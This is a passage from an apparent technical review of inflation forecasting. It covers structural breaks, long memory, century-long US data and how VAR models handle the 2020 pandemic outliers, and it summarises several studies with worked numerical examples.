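The likely reason is the "natural" rate of unemployment, at which inflation neither rises nor falls. An equation that uses the level of unemployment has this rate built into its constant. Suppose the old data put the natural rate at 6 percent, and each point of unemployment below that raises inflation by half a point a year. If the natural rate has since fallen to 4.5 percent and unemployment is also 4.5 percent, the equation wrongly predicts that inflation will rise by 0.75 points, and it repeats the error every year that unemployment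 stays there. An equation that uses the change in unemployment doesn't contain a natural rate, so a fall in that rate harms its forecasts much less. Before discarding old data, a forecaster could therefore check whether a different form of the equation removes the coefficient that changed.

A forecaster could have found the break without hindsight. With the full sample and the level of unemployment, the Bai–Perron test placed the last break in October 1983 at every forecast origin. Forecasts that dropped the data before that break did about as well as forecasts that simply assumed a 1984 start.

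Tian also let statistical criteria choose the number of lags, which gives twelve comparisons across the two starting dates and the two unemployment measures. The plain average over starting dates beat the expanding window in all twelve, and the rolling window lost to the expanding window in ten. If the rolling window kept the length of the first estimation sample, about 38 years in the full data, it probably lost because it dropped the calm 1960s and kept the 1970s as it moved forward.

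These results are quite uncertain. Tian reported no significance tests, and ten years of overlapping 12-month forecasts contain only about ten separate outcomes. With ten methods and several versions of the equation, some of the lowest ratios, such as the 0.58, are probably partly due to luck. The gap between 2.31 and 1.02 is much less likely to be.

### Breaks or long memory

Economists disagree about whether occasional breaks cause the slow movements in inflation. Another possible explanation is long memory, in which the effect of a shock fades much more slowly than in an autoregression. The speed depends on a parameter d. At d = 0, the model has only ordinary autoregressive dynamics, while at d = 1, shocks have permanent effects.

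Long-memory models and break models treat old data very differently. In the simplest long-memory model with d = 0.5, the forecast gives half its weight to the latest month, an eighth to the month before, and a sixteenth to the month before that. The weights then shrink so slowly that all the data from more than 40 months ago still get 9 percent in total. A break model gives no weight to the average from before the break.

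In practice, it is hard to tell which model is right. Hyung and Franses (2001), in *Structural breaks and long memory in US inflation rates*, show that a few jumps in a series' average make the usual estimators indicate long memory, and that more or larger jumps raise the estimate of d. Break tests also find spurious breaks in long-memory data.

The study then compared the models' forecasts of 23 American consumer price series, from the overall index down to potatoes. The data began in 1967, and the forecasts covered January 1991 to August 2000. The study's break model allows only the average to shift and estimates persistence from the whole sample, much like the compromise suggested by the British break tests.

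For overall inflation over the next 12 months, the break model's root mean squared forecast error was 21 percent lower than a fixed autoregression's, and the long-memory model's was 20 percent lower. The break model beat the autoregression in 20 of the 23 series, and the long-memory model beat it in 16. The autoregression's estimate of average inflation was based partly on data from the 1970s, so its longer-range forecasts kept returning to a rate that no longer applied.

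Neither the break model nor the long-memory model was consistently more accurate. When Hyung and Franses re-estimated the models monthly, the break model was more accurate for 14 series and less accurate for 9. When they estimated the models only once, at the end of 1990, the long-memory model was more accurate for 18 series and less accurate for 5. A break model must be re-estimated on new data to detect a new break, while a long-memory model adjusts to a new level without re-estimation. That flexibility made forecasts much less accurate for some volatile series. For fruit and vegetables, where the break test found no breaks, the long-memory model's 12-month forecast errors were 68 percent larger than the autoregression's.

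Hyung and Franses did not test whether the gains over the autoregression were statistically significant. They did test whether combining the break and long-memory forecasts improved accuracy one month ahead, and found that it helped for only 5 of the 23 series. This makes the theoretical dispute less urgent for a forecaster, because both models gained by no longer relying on the old average, and how they did so mattered less.

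### When the break is small or its date uncertain

Forecast contests built around one famous break may exaggerate the value of short samples. Boot and Pick tested a wide range of American series for breaks that mattered for forecasting. They found hardly any in the price series, while some consumption and orders series had such a break in up to 70 percent of the ten-year windows.

From the mid-1980s, a standard break test found breaks in many more series than Boot and Pick's test did. Around 2009, after the financial crisis, the two tests found breaks in similar numbers of series. Boot and Pick's test then found far fewer relevant breaks, while the standard test went on finding many. This is partly because a break moves towards the start of the window as time passes, and an early break has to be larger to matter.

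Altansukh and Osborn (2021), in *Using structural break inference for forecasting time series*, address the difficulty of dating a break. They find all the break dates that the data cannot rule out at the 95 percent level, make a forecast from the data after each date, and average the forecasts. When the break is sharp, there are few such dates and the result is close to the usual post-break forecast, but when the break is doubtful, there are more dates and the average includes more old data.

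One test used American productivity growth, not inflation, with 20 quarterly forecasts from 2014 to 2018. In manufacturing, where a break occurred around 2010, using only the data after the estimated break date cut the mean squared forecast error by 14 percent compared with using the full sample. Averaging over the possible break dates cut it by 22 percent, which was significant at the 5 percent level. In the wider business sector, where the full data showed no break in the coefficients, using a single estimated date raised the error by 17 percent and averaging raised it by 5 percent.

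A plain average over all starting dates came close to both results, with a 17 percent reduction in manufacturing and a 2 percent increase in the business sector. Altansukh and Osborn's method might suit British inflation, where the date of the last break is much less certain for some price measures than for others. The percentages would probably differ, though, because inflation is usually more persistent than productivity growth.

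### Contests scored on calm years

Most of these forecasts cover the Great Moderation or its aftermath. Hyung and Franses evaluated their forecasts on the 1990s. Core inflation stayed between about 1 and 3 percent during the ten years Tian's forecasts cover. In such years, a model does well if it gives little weight to data from the 1970s and keeps its forecast close to recent inflation, whether or not it would forecast well during another oil shock.

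The result of the contest run by Groen and colleagues depended heavily on the scoring period. Their model with many predictors and both kinds of break beat the benchmark by 12 to 15 percent from 1985 onwards. Adding 1980 to 1984 to the test period removed almost all of this advantage. Those five years make up only a sixth of the longer period, but inflation was high and then fell fast, and squaring the errors gives such episodes a lot of weight.

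A few turbulent quarters can reverse a lead that a forecasting model gained over many calm years. Suppose, for illustration, that a short-sample model has typical errors of 0.9 points in 96 calm quarters and a long-sample model has errors of 1.0. The short-sample model's sum of squared errors is then lower by about 18. If it misses by 5.5 points in each of the four turbulent quarters that follow and the long-sample model misses by 5, its sum rises by 21 more than the long-sample model's, and the long-sample model wins over the full 25 years. A contest that ended before the turbulent quarters would show a clear win for the short sample, quite possibly a statistically significant one, because a significance test can only account for the kinds of luck that appear in the data.

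In 2008, oil prices drove American headline inflation up and then sharply down, and it recovered within months. A forecaster who treated such swings as noise scored well. Few large rises in inflation lasted between 1985 and 2020, so the contests couldn't show which models would react too slowly to one.

Groen and colleagues also scored the two ends of the forecast distribution separately. For GDP prices a year ahead, from 1985 onwards, their model with both kinds of break was 29 percent better than the benchmark when the score emphasised unusually low inflation, and 1 percent better when it emphasised unusually high inflation. With the early 1980s included, the model was 25 percent worse than the benchmark on the high-inflation score.

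## Estimates from data reaching back to 1900

The years before 1955 include several large and sudden rises in inflation, which most of those contests lacked. Forecasters usually leave these years out, partly because the United States was on the gold standard until 1933 and controlled many prices during the Second World War. In *What Do Long Data Tell Us About the Inflation Hike Post COVID-19*, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (2022) estimated the same model on American data from 1900 to 2021 and again on data from 1955 to 2021. Their estimates implied that most of the rise in inflation by 2021 would be temporary when they used the longer sample, but lasting when they used the shorter one.

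### How the model splits inflation

The model uses annual figures for output per person, consumer price inflation and the short-term interest rate, and splits each series into a permanent and a passing component. For inflation,

inflation(t) = P(t) + c(t)

The permanent component P(t) is roughly where inflation would settle if no more shocks arrived, much like an inflation target that the central bank may never have announced. It changes according to

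P(t) − P(t−1) = ρ × [P(t−1) − P(t−2)] + ψ × e(t)

where e(t) is a shock with standard deviation 1 and ψ sets the size of a typical lasting change. If ρ is positive, each change leads to smaller ones in the same direction. The passing component c(t) depends on the current shocks and on last year's passing components of all three series, and it fades over time.

Nobody can observe either component, so Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe infer them from how the three series move together. Interest rates help because a lasting one-point rise in inflation eventually raises the interest rate by about one point.

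The split between permanent and temporary changes in inflation matters most for forecasts more than a year ahead. Suppose inflation rises from 2 to 4.77 percent, about as much as it rose between 2019 and 2021, and the temporary part of the rise halves each year. If 0.51 points of the rise are permanent, the forecast for three years later is 2.8 percent. If 2.38 points are permanent, the forecast is 4.4 percent, and a central bank with a 2 percent target has to do far more to bring inflation back down.

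### Results from the two samples

Those two numbers are the study's estimates. The table also includes the updated version, *What Do Long Data Tell Us about the Permanent Component of Inflation?* (Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe, 2024), which added data for 2022. All figures are in percentage points.

| Version | Rise in inflation | Permanent part, data from 1900 | Permanent part, data from 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|
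| 2022 paper, change from 2019 to 2021 | 2.77 | 0.51 | 2.38 |
| 2024 version, change from 2019 to 2022 | 6.0 | 1.3 | 5.0 |

In both versions, the permanent share is about a fifth on the long sample and more than four fifths on the short one. In another draft, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe assumed that lasting inflation feeds fully into interest rates, and the 2022 results barely changed, at 0.55 and 2.37.

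The 2022 paper also projected the permanent component to 2030. If it was 2 percent in 2019, it would reach 2.6 percent by 2030 on the long sample and 4.9 percent on the short one. The paper gives no range of uncertainty, which is a serious omission. The model has about 36 coefficients and shock sizes to estimate, and the short sample has only 67 years of data, so the assumptions made before estimation probably influence the results a good deal.

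### Why the early data change the answer

Annual inflation rates from the Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1913-* show the difference between the two periods.

| Episode | Before | Peak | After | Years from low to peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First World War and influenza | 0.9% (1915) | 17.8% (1917) | −10.9% (1921) | 2 |
| Entry into the Second World War | 0.7% (1940) | 10.9% (1942) | 1.6% (1944) | 2 |
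| End of wartime price controls | 2.3% (1945) | 14.4% (1947) | −1.0% (1949) | 2 |
| Korean War | 1.1% (1950) | 7.9% (1951) | 0.8% (1953) | 1 |
| Inflation of the 1970s | 1.3% (1964) | 13.5% (1980) | 3.2% (1983) | 16 |
| Covid-19 pandemic | 1.2% (2020) | 8.0% (2022) | 2.6% (2025) | 2 |

In estimates from the long sample, the permanent component of inflation rose by only 2 points between 1915 and 1918, while inflation itself rose by 16. The permanent component rose by 5 points between 1960 and 1980, its largest increase since 1900. In a sample that starts in 1955, the gradual rise in inflation in the 1970s is the main example of a large rise, so the model treats the next large rise as lasting too. When the sample includes the earlier spikes, the model treats a fast rise as more likely to fade.

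Stock and Watson's trend-and-noise model gives a rough idea of how different the two estimates are. A forecaster would attribute 18 percent of a surprise to the trend if the typical step in the trend were a fifth as large as the noise. Attributing 86 percent would require steps more than twice as large as the noise.

Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe find the long-sample result more convincing because the pandemic resembled the crises before 1955 more than anything since. They admit that neither the model nor the data can settle the matter and call their study a proof of concept.

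The historical comparison is also less clear than claimed. Inflation had already reached 17.8 percent in 1917, before the influenza arrived, so the war explains that spike better than the pandemic does. Inflation then stayed above 15 percent until 1920, so a central bank expecting it to pass would have waited years. The sample from 1955 also contains a sudden spike, when inflation rose from 3.3 percent in 1972 to 11.1 percent in 1974, then fell to 5.7 percent in 1976. But it started rising again before it had returned to its 1972 level, so this episode may have strengthened the short sample's link between high inflation and lasting inflation.

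### What happened after 2021

The long sample's estimate was much closer to later inflation than the short sample's. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Year-over-Year Inflation Rate*, average inflation falls from 8.0 percent in 2022 to 4.1 percent in 2023, just under 3 percent in 2024 and 2.7 percent in 2025. Adding the permanent increases estimated in the 2024 version to 2019's inflation rate of 1.8 percent gives about 3.1 percent for the long sample, 0.4 points above the 2025 rate, and 6.8 percent for the short sample, 4.1 points above it.

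The first version came out in August 2022, when inflation was still above 8 percent, so hindsight can't explain this success. However, the long sample was less useful for predicting the near future. Its estimates through 2021 suggested that most of the increase would fade, but inflation rose another 3.3 points in 2022.

The fall in inflation doesn't prove that the long sample was right, because the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to above 5 percent by mid-2023. Later shocks can move the permanent component, so it could have risen by 5 points, as the short sample implies, before the Federal Reserve brought it down again. Or most of the increase in inflation could have been temporary and would have faded with much smaller rate rises.

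Unemployment passed 10 percent when the Federal Reserve brought down inflation in the early 1980s but stayed below 5 percent in 2023–25, which is easier to explain if most of the recent inflation was temporary. But the interest rate rises may also have convinced firms and workers that the Federal Reserve would bring inflation back to 2 percent, and that can lower inflation without much unemployment.

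Even with the long-sample result, Schmitt-Grohé told a conference in January 2023 that the right response was to raise the interest rate temporarily and then bring it back down, according to Bloomberg's *US Inflation May Not Be So Bad, Pre-World War II Data Suggest*. Her forecast therefore already included some tightening.

Inflation rose again in 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the 12-month rate at 4.2 percent in May and 3.7 percent in September, and analysts estimated about 4 percent for October (Rainey, 2026, *Inflation Rate Flirts With 4% as Prices Keep Climbing*). That is still closer to the long-sample figure, but energy prices drove much of the new increase, so it is weak evidence on whether the earlier increase was permanent.

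### The gold standard and wartime price controls

Under the gold standard, inflation spikes faded partly because of the regime itself. The St. Louis Fed notes that deflation followed the Civil War and the First World War as governments made their currencies convertible into gold again. A central bank with an inflation target tries to bring inflation back to 2 percent, but it doesn't try to reverse earlier price rises.

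Benati and Benigno, in *Gibson's Paradox and the Natural Rate of Interest*, describe the gold standard as a regime that keeps inflation stationary around an average near zero. The permanent component of inflation would then probably have moved little in those years, so including them lowers the estimated size of lasting shocks, even if such shocks are now larger. Cogley, Sargent and Surico (2015), in *Price-level uncertainty and stability in the UK*, found this kind of change in British data for 1791–2011. For much of the nineteenth century, trend inflation was close to zero and hardly moved, while temporary inflation varied. After the Second World War, temporary inflation varied much less and the trend varied more.

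This is a problem for the long-sample estimate because the model keeps the typical size of each shock constant from 1900 on. If passing shocks were much larger before 1955 than they are now, the model will overstate how much they contributed to a recent rise in inflation. A model with stochastic volatility would avoid this, but the early spikes would then probably have little influence on an estimate for 2021. The value of the old data in this study therefore depends heavily on assuming that shock sizes are constant.

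In the slides for the later version, *What do Long Data Tell Us About the Inflation Hike Post COVID-19*, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (2023) reply to the concern about changing regimes by showing that output, inflation and interest rates respond to monetary shocks in much the same way in both samples. This is a good reply to the claim that monetary policy used to work differently. It doesn't address the relative size of lasting and temporary shocks, which can change even if the response to each shock stays the same.

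In *Drifts and volatilities under measurement error*, Amir-Ahmadi, Matthes and Wang (2016) estimated a VAR with drifting coefficients and stochastic volatility on US data from 1914 to 2011. A monetary shock of a given size had surprisingly similar effects throughout, but the size of the shocks changed a great deal, as did the persistence and long-run averages of the series. These features changed at different times, so Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues prefer a single flexible model of the whole period to choosing a starting date in advance.

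The gold standard can't explain why the spikes of 1942, 1947 and 1951 faded, since all three came after 1933. Price controls make the 1940s hard to interpret, because they held down recorded inflation during the war and prices jumped when the government removed them. The 1947 peak therefore partly reflects wartime inflation that appeared late. The White House's *Historical Parallels to Today's Inflationary Episode* (July 2021) identified the years just after the war as potentially the most relevant precedent and attributed their inflation to the end of controls, supply shortages and pent-up demand. Shortages and pent-up demand returned in 2021, but there were no comparable controls to remove.

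### The quality of the early price data

Random errors in a price index can look like temporary changes in inflation. If the index is one percent too high in a single year, measured inflation is about a point too high that year and a point too low the next. Kaufmann (2016), in *Is Deflation Costly After All?*, reproduced the weaknesses of nineteenth-century price data using modern data and found that these weaknesses made inflation look more volatile and less persistent than it was.

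The official American index is better than that, but its first years are partly a reconstruction. The Bureau of Labor Statistics studied family budgets in 1917–19, began publishing indexes for 32 cities in 1919, and produced a regular national index only from 1921, with estimates back to 1913. Statisticians therefore compiled the figures for the start of the First World War spike afterwards. Trade unions also insisted during the Second World War that the index grossly understated inflation, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Taking the Measure of Prices and Inflation* (2011). If they were right, inflation was higher during the war and rose less sharply after it than the record shows.

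Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe checked how much this might matter by letting measurement error explain up to 20 percent of the variation in each series before 1955, compared with 10 percent afterwards. This raised the estimated permanent part of the 2019–21 rise in inflation from 0.51 to 0.89 percentage points. The relative change is large, but the new estimate is still well below the short sample's 2.38. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Natural Rate Shocks* (Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe, 2022), which describes the model in more detail, reports that measurement error explained 12 times as much of the variation in the change in inflation before 1955 as after it. Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues, however, found large errors in the early output data but much smaller ones in inflation.

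Better measurement could also strengthen the case for using old data. Gerlach and Stuart (2025), in *Missing Persistence*, corrected for measurement error in American inflation from 1784 to 2023. The correction more than doubled estimated persistence before 1913, so that persistence looked almost unchanged over the last 140 years. If this is right, old data are more relevant to present-day inflation than they seem, though the early spikes also lasted longer than uncorrected figures suggest. The result also casts doubt on Benati's finding of little persistence under the gold standard.

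### One model and one country

The results come from one model of one country, estimated on samples with two different starting dates. A sample starting in 1946 would also be useful, because it would exclude the gold standard and the world wars but include the spikes of 1947 and 1951. If the permanent share were still small, the case for using those spikes as precedents would be much stronger. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe estimated the model on data from 1946 to 2007, but they were studying interest rates, and the sample ends long before the pandemic.

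Researchers have studied long inflation histories in other countries but have not repeated this test. In *Have We Under-Estimated Inflation Persistence Before WW1?*, Gerlach and Stuart (2025) applied their correction to data from 14 other economies between 1842 and 1913, and estimated persistence again roughly doubled. In *Persistence, Mean Reversion and Nonlinearities in Inflation Rates*, Gil-Alana and Gupta used more than a century of data for each of 29 countries. They found evidence of permanent shocks to inflation only in Russia, and long memory in 17 countries. Their result challenges the model's assumption that inflation has a permanent component. If even the largest shocks eventually fade, a forecast that treats most of the 2021 rise as permanent will tend to be too high at long horizons.

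## Model estimates with and without the pandemic months

Forecasters had long argued about whether to drop old data, but in 2020 they had to decide whether to drop the latest months. The US unemployment rate rose by 0.7 percentage points in March, about seven times its typical monthly change, and by another 10 points in April, to 14.7 percent.

Most of the research on this question uses VARs. With one lag, a VAR is

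y(t) = C + B·y(t−1) + e(t)

where y(t) is a list of variables, such as inflation, employment and consumption, C is a list of constants and B is a table of coefficients. With 16 variables and 12 lags, each equation has 193 coefficients. Forecasters therefore usually add a prior, a starting assumption that pulls the coefficients towards plausible values unless the data strongly disagree. The most common one, the Minnesota prior, assumes that each variable tends to stay where it was last month.

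### How two months can outweigh thirty years

Suppose that the typical monthly change in unemployment is 0.1 points, and that over 400 ordinary months a change in one month has tended to bring a change 0.3 times as large in the next. With x(t) as the change measured in units of 0.1 points, the least squares estimate of this coefficient is

b = Σ x(t−1)·x(t) / Σ x(t−1)²

The ordinary months contribute 120 to the top of the fraction and 400 to the bottom. March and April 2020 contribute a change of 7 followed by a change of 100, which adds 700 to the top and only 49 to the bottom, so the estimate jumps from 0.3 to 1.8. The model now predicts that any rise in unemployment will be followed by a larger one the next month. It forecasts a further rise of 18 points for May, when unemployment fell.

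Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022) found much the same in *Addressing COVID-19 outliers in BVARs with stochastic volatility*, which estimated VARs on 16 monthly American series starting in 1959. With data through April 2020, the standard version predicted that payroll employment would fall at an annual rate of 136 percent in May, or about 11 percent that month.

### Four ways to treat the months

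The simplest treatment is to leave out the pandemic months. Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, kept their pre-pandemic model and excluded the crisis observations from the estimation. This sets w(t) to 0 for March to June 2020 and to 1 for every other month in the weighted sum that defines an estimation window.

Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, kept the months but let their shocks be larger:

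y(t) = C + B·y(t−1) + s(t)·e(t)

The scale factor s(t) is 1 until February 2020 and takes a separate value in each of March, April and May. After that it decays, so that j months after May it is

s = 1 + (s_May − 1) × ρ^j

Dividing the whole equation by s(t) brings the shocks back to normal size:

y(t)/s(t) = C/s(t) + B·y(t−1)/s(t) + e(t)

Least squares adds up squared errors, so each month's squared error now counts 1/s(t)² as much as before. A month whose shocks are ten times normal size gets one hundredth of the normal weight. The same rule gives the best weights for data from before a break when only the shock size has changed. Lenza and Primiceri's estimates of s were about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May, which gives weights of 1/289, 1/4,900 and 1/400. In the unemployment example, giving April a weight of 1/4,900 brings the estimate back from 1.8 to 0.30.

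Carriero and colleagues did not tell their model when the extreme months occurred. Leaving aside the links between variables, the shock to variable j is

v(j,t) = o(j,t) × √λ(j,t) × e(j,t)

where λ is the ordinary stochastic volatility, which drifts slowly:

log λ(j,t) = log λ(j,t−1) + η(j,t)

The outlier term o(j,t) equals 1 in most months. With a small probability it takes a value between 2 and 20, for that variable and that month only. The idea comes from a 2016 version of the trend-and-noise model of inflation. The version Carriero and colleagues prefer also allows smaller and more frequent outliers.

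Cascaldi-Garcia (2023), in *Pandemic Priors*, gave each month from March to August 2020 its own dummy variable, an amount d(t) added to the constant in that month alone:

y(t) = C + d(t) + B·y(t−1) + e(t)

An unrestricted dummy d(t) absorbs everything unusual about the month, which is equivalent to dropping the month. Cascaldi-Garcia therefore put a prior on the dummies, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1/φ times that of the variable's normal shocks. A large φ forces the dummies towards zero, so the model treats the months as ordinary data. The best-supported value was φ = 0.05, so a dummy can easily be 20 times the size of a normal shock.

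The uncertain dummy is similar to Lenza and Primiceri's method, although Cascaldi-Garcia presents it as a way to avoid their assumption that every variable's shocks grew by the same factor. The dummy adds 1/φ² to a normal shock variance of 1, so a month with φ = 0.05 counts as if its variance were 401 times normal. The month's weight is therefore 1/401, almost exactly what a scale factor of 20 would give. This weight is the same for every variable, even though the estimated dummies differ.

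| Treatment | Weight of April 2020 in the estimates | Shock size expected in later months |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 1 | Larger than before, permanently |
| Dropping the months | 0 | Normal |
| Scale factors | 1/4,900 | High at first, then decaying |
| Stochastic volatility with outliers | Differs by variable | Somewhat raised, with occasional outliers |
| Dummies with φ = 0.05 | 1/401 | Normal |

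### Output and employment

Lenza and Primiceri estimated their VAR on monthly American data on unemployment, employment, consumption and prices from December 1988 to May 2020. They left out earlier data because inflation had reacted less to economic activity since the 1990s. When they treated the spring 2020 months as ordinary data, the estimated effects of an unemployment shock exploded. When they used the scale factors, the effects were very similar to those from a sample ending in February 2020. They concluded that dropping the pandemic months was acceptable for estimating coefficients, and much better than treating them as normal.

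Cascaldi-Garcia used a longer sample of eight monthly series from January 1975 to December 2022. The six extreme months made up about 1 percent of it. Without dummies for these months, the model predicted in December 2022 that unemployment would reach about 4.5 percent by the end of 2023 and that employment would keep falling. With them, it predicted unemployment of about 4 percent and almost no change in employment. After a typical shock to corporate bond markets, employment fell by 0.15 percent within two months in the model without dummies, compared with about nine months in the model with them. Dropping the months or using Lenza and Primiceri's scale factors gave nearly the same results as the dummies.

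Good coefficient estimates did not guarantee good forecasts in 2020. Carriero and colleagues' model with ordinary stochastic volatility predicted that payrolls would fall at an annual rate of 17.8 percent in May, and their model with outliers predicted a fall of 20.1 percent. Both forecasts were far more sensible than a fall of 136 percent, but employment started to recover that month, so all three had the wrong sign.

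A model can exclude April 2020 when estimating its coefficients and still use that month as the starting point of its forecast. In an autoregression with a persistence of 0.9, a variable that is 50 points below its average today is forecast to be 45 points below it next month, however carefully the 0.9 was estimated. Schorfheide and Song ran into this problem in the July 2020 version of their paper. Forecasts from coefficients estimated on data through 2019 looked more stable than those from updated coefficients, but they showed a long-lasting loss of output because the model treated the collapse as highly persistent. American GDP in fact returned to its earlier trend.

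According to the version published in 2024, the model, which combined 11 monthly and quarterly series, forecast poorly in the second quarter of 2020 but then did about as well as the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

### Inflation

American prices moved much less than employment in the spring of 2020. Carriero and colleagues defined an outlier as an observation more than five times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data) from the series' median. Payroll growth had such outliers only during the pandemic, while inflation had them only before it.

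How a model treats the pandemic months matters little for the estimated dependence of American inflation on its own past. In Cascaldi-Garcia's VAR, the coefficient linking the consumer spending price index to its own previous value was essentially the same with and without the dummies, and so was the price forecast for 2023. In Lenza and Primiceri's forecasts, prices dipped, rebounded and returned to their earlier trend, even though the slump in employment lasted for years.

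Carriero and colleagues also tested whether allowing for outliers would have improved forecasts before the pandemic. They made forecasts from 1975 to 2017 using revised data and an expanding window. The table compares their preferred outlier model with a model that has ordinary stochastic volatility, and numbers below 1 favour the outlier model. The distribution score evaluates the whole range of predicted outcomes.

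| Variable | Root mean squared error, 12 months | Root mean squared error, 24 months | Distribution score, 12 months | Distribution score, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending prices | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Producer prices | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Payroll employment | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Real personal income | 1.01 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Allowing for outliers made the central forecast for consumer prices very slightly worse and improved the forecast distribution only at two years ahead. The gains were much larger for income, which has had many one-off jumps. A forecaster who cares only about inflation has little reason to use the outlier model in ordinary times.

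Bobeica and Hartwig (2021), in *The COVID-19 shock and challenges for time series models*, estimated 40 versions of the Phillips curve for euro area inflation excluding energy and food, using four measures of slack and various measures of expected inflation. The samples began in 1995 or 1999. Adding just the first three quarters of 2020 reduced the slope, which is the estimated response of inflation to slack, by about 40 to 50 percent. The change was not statistically significant, but it did affect the forecasts.

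Suppose a sample has 100 ordinary quarters and one in which slack is ten times its usual size but inflation doesn't respond. That quarter adds as much to the denominator of the slope formula as the other 100 combined and nothing to the numerator, so the estimated slope halves. An extreme value of slack can therefore distort the inflation equation even when inflation is calm.

Bobeica and Hartwig tried replacing the usual normal distribution of shocks with Student's t-distribution, which makes very large shocks less improbable. The fatter tails reduce the weight of observations with large errors. If z is the size of an error relative to a typical one and ν sets how fat the tails are, the weight in a single equation is

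w = (ν + 1) / (ν + z²)

In a VAR with n variables and uncorrelated shocks, it is

w = (ν + n) / (ν + z1² + … + zn²)

If ν = 4, which is close to their estimates, a Phillips curve estimated alone gives the full weight of 1 to a quarter in which the forecast error is ten times its typical size for output but typical for inflation, because only the inflation error counts. A VAR of inflation and the output gap also counts the output error, so the quarter's weight drops to 0.06.

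Their results fit this. In a simple version with the output gap, the Phillips curve's slope fell from 0.089 to 0.059 when they estimated the curve alone with fat-tailed errors, but only from 0.085 to 0.084 when they estimated it as part of a VAR. In a larger VAR with data from 1980, the response of inflation to a GDP shock flattened under normal errors and barely changed under fat-tailed ones.

A stable estimate doesn't show that the true slope was stable, because the VAR gives 2020 so little weight that those quarters could hardly have changed the estimate. Measurement error is a better reason to ignore them. Bobeica and Hartwig warn that early estimates of slack during the pandemic may be wrong, and a lockdown reduces what the economy can produce as well as what people buy, so a fall in output overstates the slack. A forecaster who accepted the flatter slope would also have expected little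 inflation from the 2021 recovery.

The 2020 data changed the coefficients and inflation forecasts more in Bobeica and Hartwig's time-varying Phillips curves than in their fixed-coefficient ones, much as Stevanović found for the United States. Averaging the forecasts from all their fixed-coefficient curves worked better than letting the coefficients vary, and the average hardly changed when they added the 2020 data. This was because the new data raised the forecasts based on the output gap and lowered the others, but forecasters can't count on such changes to cancel.

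The pandemic months can also affect an inflation equation through the prior. In the usual Minnesota prior, the standard deviation for the effect of variable j on variable i is proportional to σ(i)/σ(j), where each σ is the typical error of a simple autoregression for that variable. If the pandemic raises σ for employment tenfold and leaves σ for inflation unchanged, the standard deviation for the effect of employment on inflation shrinks to a tenth of its size, and the prior pulls that effect more strongly towards zero. Hartwig found in *Bayesian VARs and prior calibration in times of COVID-19* that routine updating made the prior very tight for the coefficients of real variables and very loose for those of prices. A forecaster who gives the pandemic months less weight therefore also has to set the prior without them.

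### How wide the forecast range should be

The main disagreement is about uncertainty. Lenza and Primiceri compared forecasts that assumed unemployment would follow the consensus path, falling to 9 percent by the end of 2020 and 7 percent a year later. Using data only through February 2020 gave broadly similar central forecasts, but the ranges for employment, consumption and prices looked too narrow. They wrote that dropping the pandemic months "vastly underestimates uncertainty", but in the version published in 2022 they said only that it may underestimate it.

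Their ranges could easily be too wide for inflation. Data ending in May 2020 contained no information about how fast the scale factor would decay, so its later path came from a prior centred on a decay of 20 percent a month. If the factor is 20 in May, it is still about 16 in June and 5 in December. It applies to every variable, including prices, which had hardly been unusual. If a normal monthly inflation shock is 2 points at an annual rate, the typical shock in the model would be 32 points in June and 10 in December. Later data can correct the decay rate, and Hartwig found that ranges from this method did narrow after some large revisions, but the common factor remains a poor description of inflation in 2020.

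Ordinary stochastic volatility has a similar problem because it treats every change in volatility as lasting. In Carriero and colleagues' estimates for payroll growth, the typical forecast error rose to nearly 60 points at an annual rate in April 2020, and the model projected that it would stay there. The version with outliers put April's volatility at about 90 but treated only about 12 of that as lasting. When Carriero and colleagues treated the extreme observations as missing, the lasting part peaked at about 8. The outlier model therefore gave much narrower forecast ranges than ordinary stochastic volatility, and treating the data as missing usually gave the narrowest.

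They then scored each model by summing, over time, the logarithm of the probability density it had given to the next month's outcomes. The table shows each model's score minus the score for ordinary stochastic volatility, so positive numbers are better.

| Period | Preferred outlier model | Extreme observations missing | Constant volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–2007 | −42 | −7 | −385 |
| March 2020–February 2021 | 225 | −740 | −8,167 |
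| July 2020–February 2021 | 3 | −66 | −618 |

Ignoring the extreme observations made the forecasts worse, even after the worst months had passed. From July 2020 the loss in log density averaged about 8 a month, which means the density was several thousand times lower. Spread evenly over the 16 variables, that is a factor of about 1.7 for each, a smaller but still meaningful error. The outlier model had almost no advantage over ordinary stochastic volatility in those later months, and it did worse in the calm years before 2008.

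These scores support Lenza and Primiceri's warning, but they cover only a year and pool all the variables. The losses may come mainly from employment and income, so they don't show that inflation ranges were too narrow by the same amount. Using dummies for the pandemic months has the same weakness as dropping them. When Carriero and colleagues gave every month from March 2020 a nearly unrestricted dummy, the central forecasts were similar to those of the outlier model, but the ranges were much narrower.

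A forecaster can estimate the coefficients and the forecast range from different data, as Pesaran and Timmermann advised for a break in the size of shocks. After the spring of 2020, that means giving the extreme months almost no weight when estimating the coefficients and widening the range separately for each variable, a lot for employment and much less for inflation.

### One extra shock on top of the old relations

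All these treatments assume that the old coefficients still applied once the extreme months had passed. Stock and Watson (2025), in *Recovering from COVID*, had enough later data to examine that assumption for economic activity. They used 128 monthly American series on consumption, employment, production, income, housing and orders, with a pre-pandemic sample from 1970 and a later one running to September 2024. Their model is

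Y(t) = Λ·F(t) + Γ·C(t) + u(t)

F(t) contains three factors, which are movements the series shared before the pandemic, and Λ describes how each series responds to them. C(t) is a single Covid factor, which is zero before March 2020, and u(t) is the part specific to each series. Stock and Watson estimated Λ on pre-pandemic data and held it fixed through the pandemic, so the Covid factor captures what the original three could not explain.

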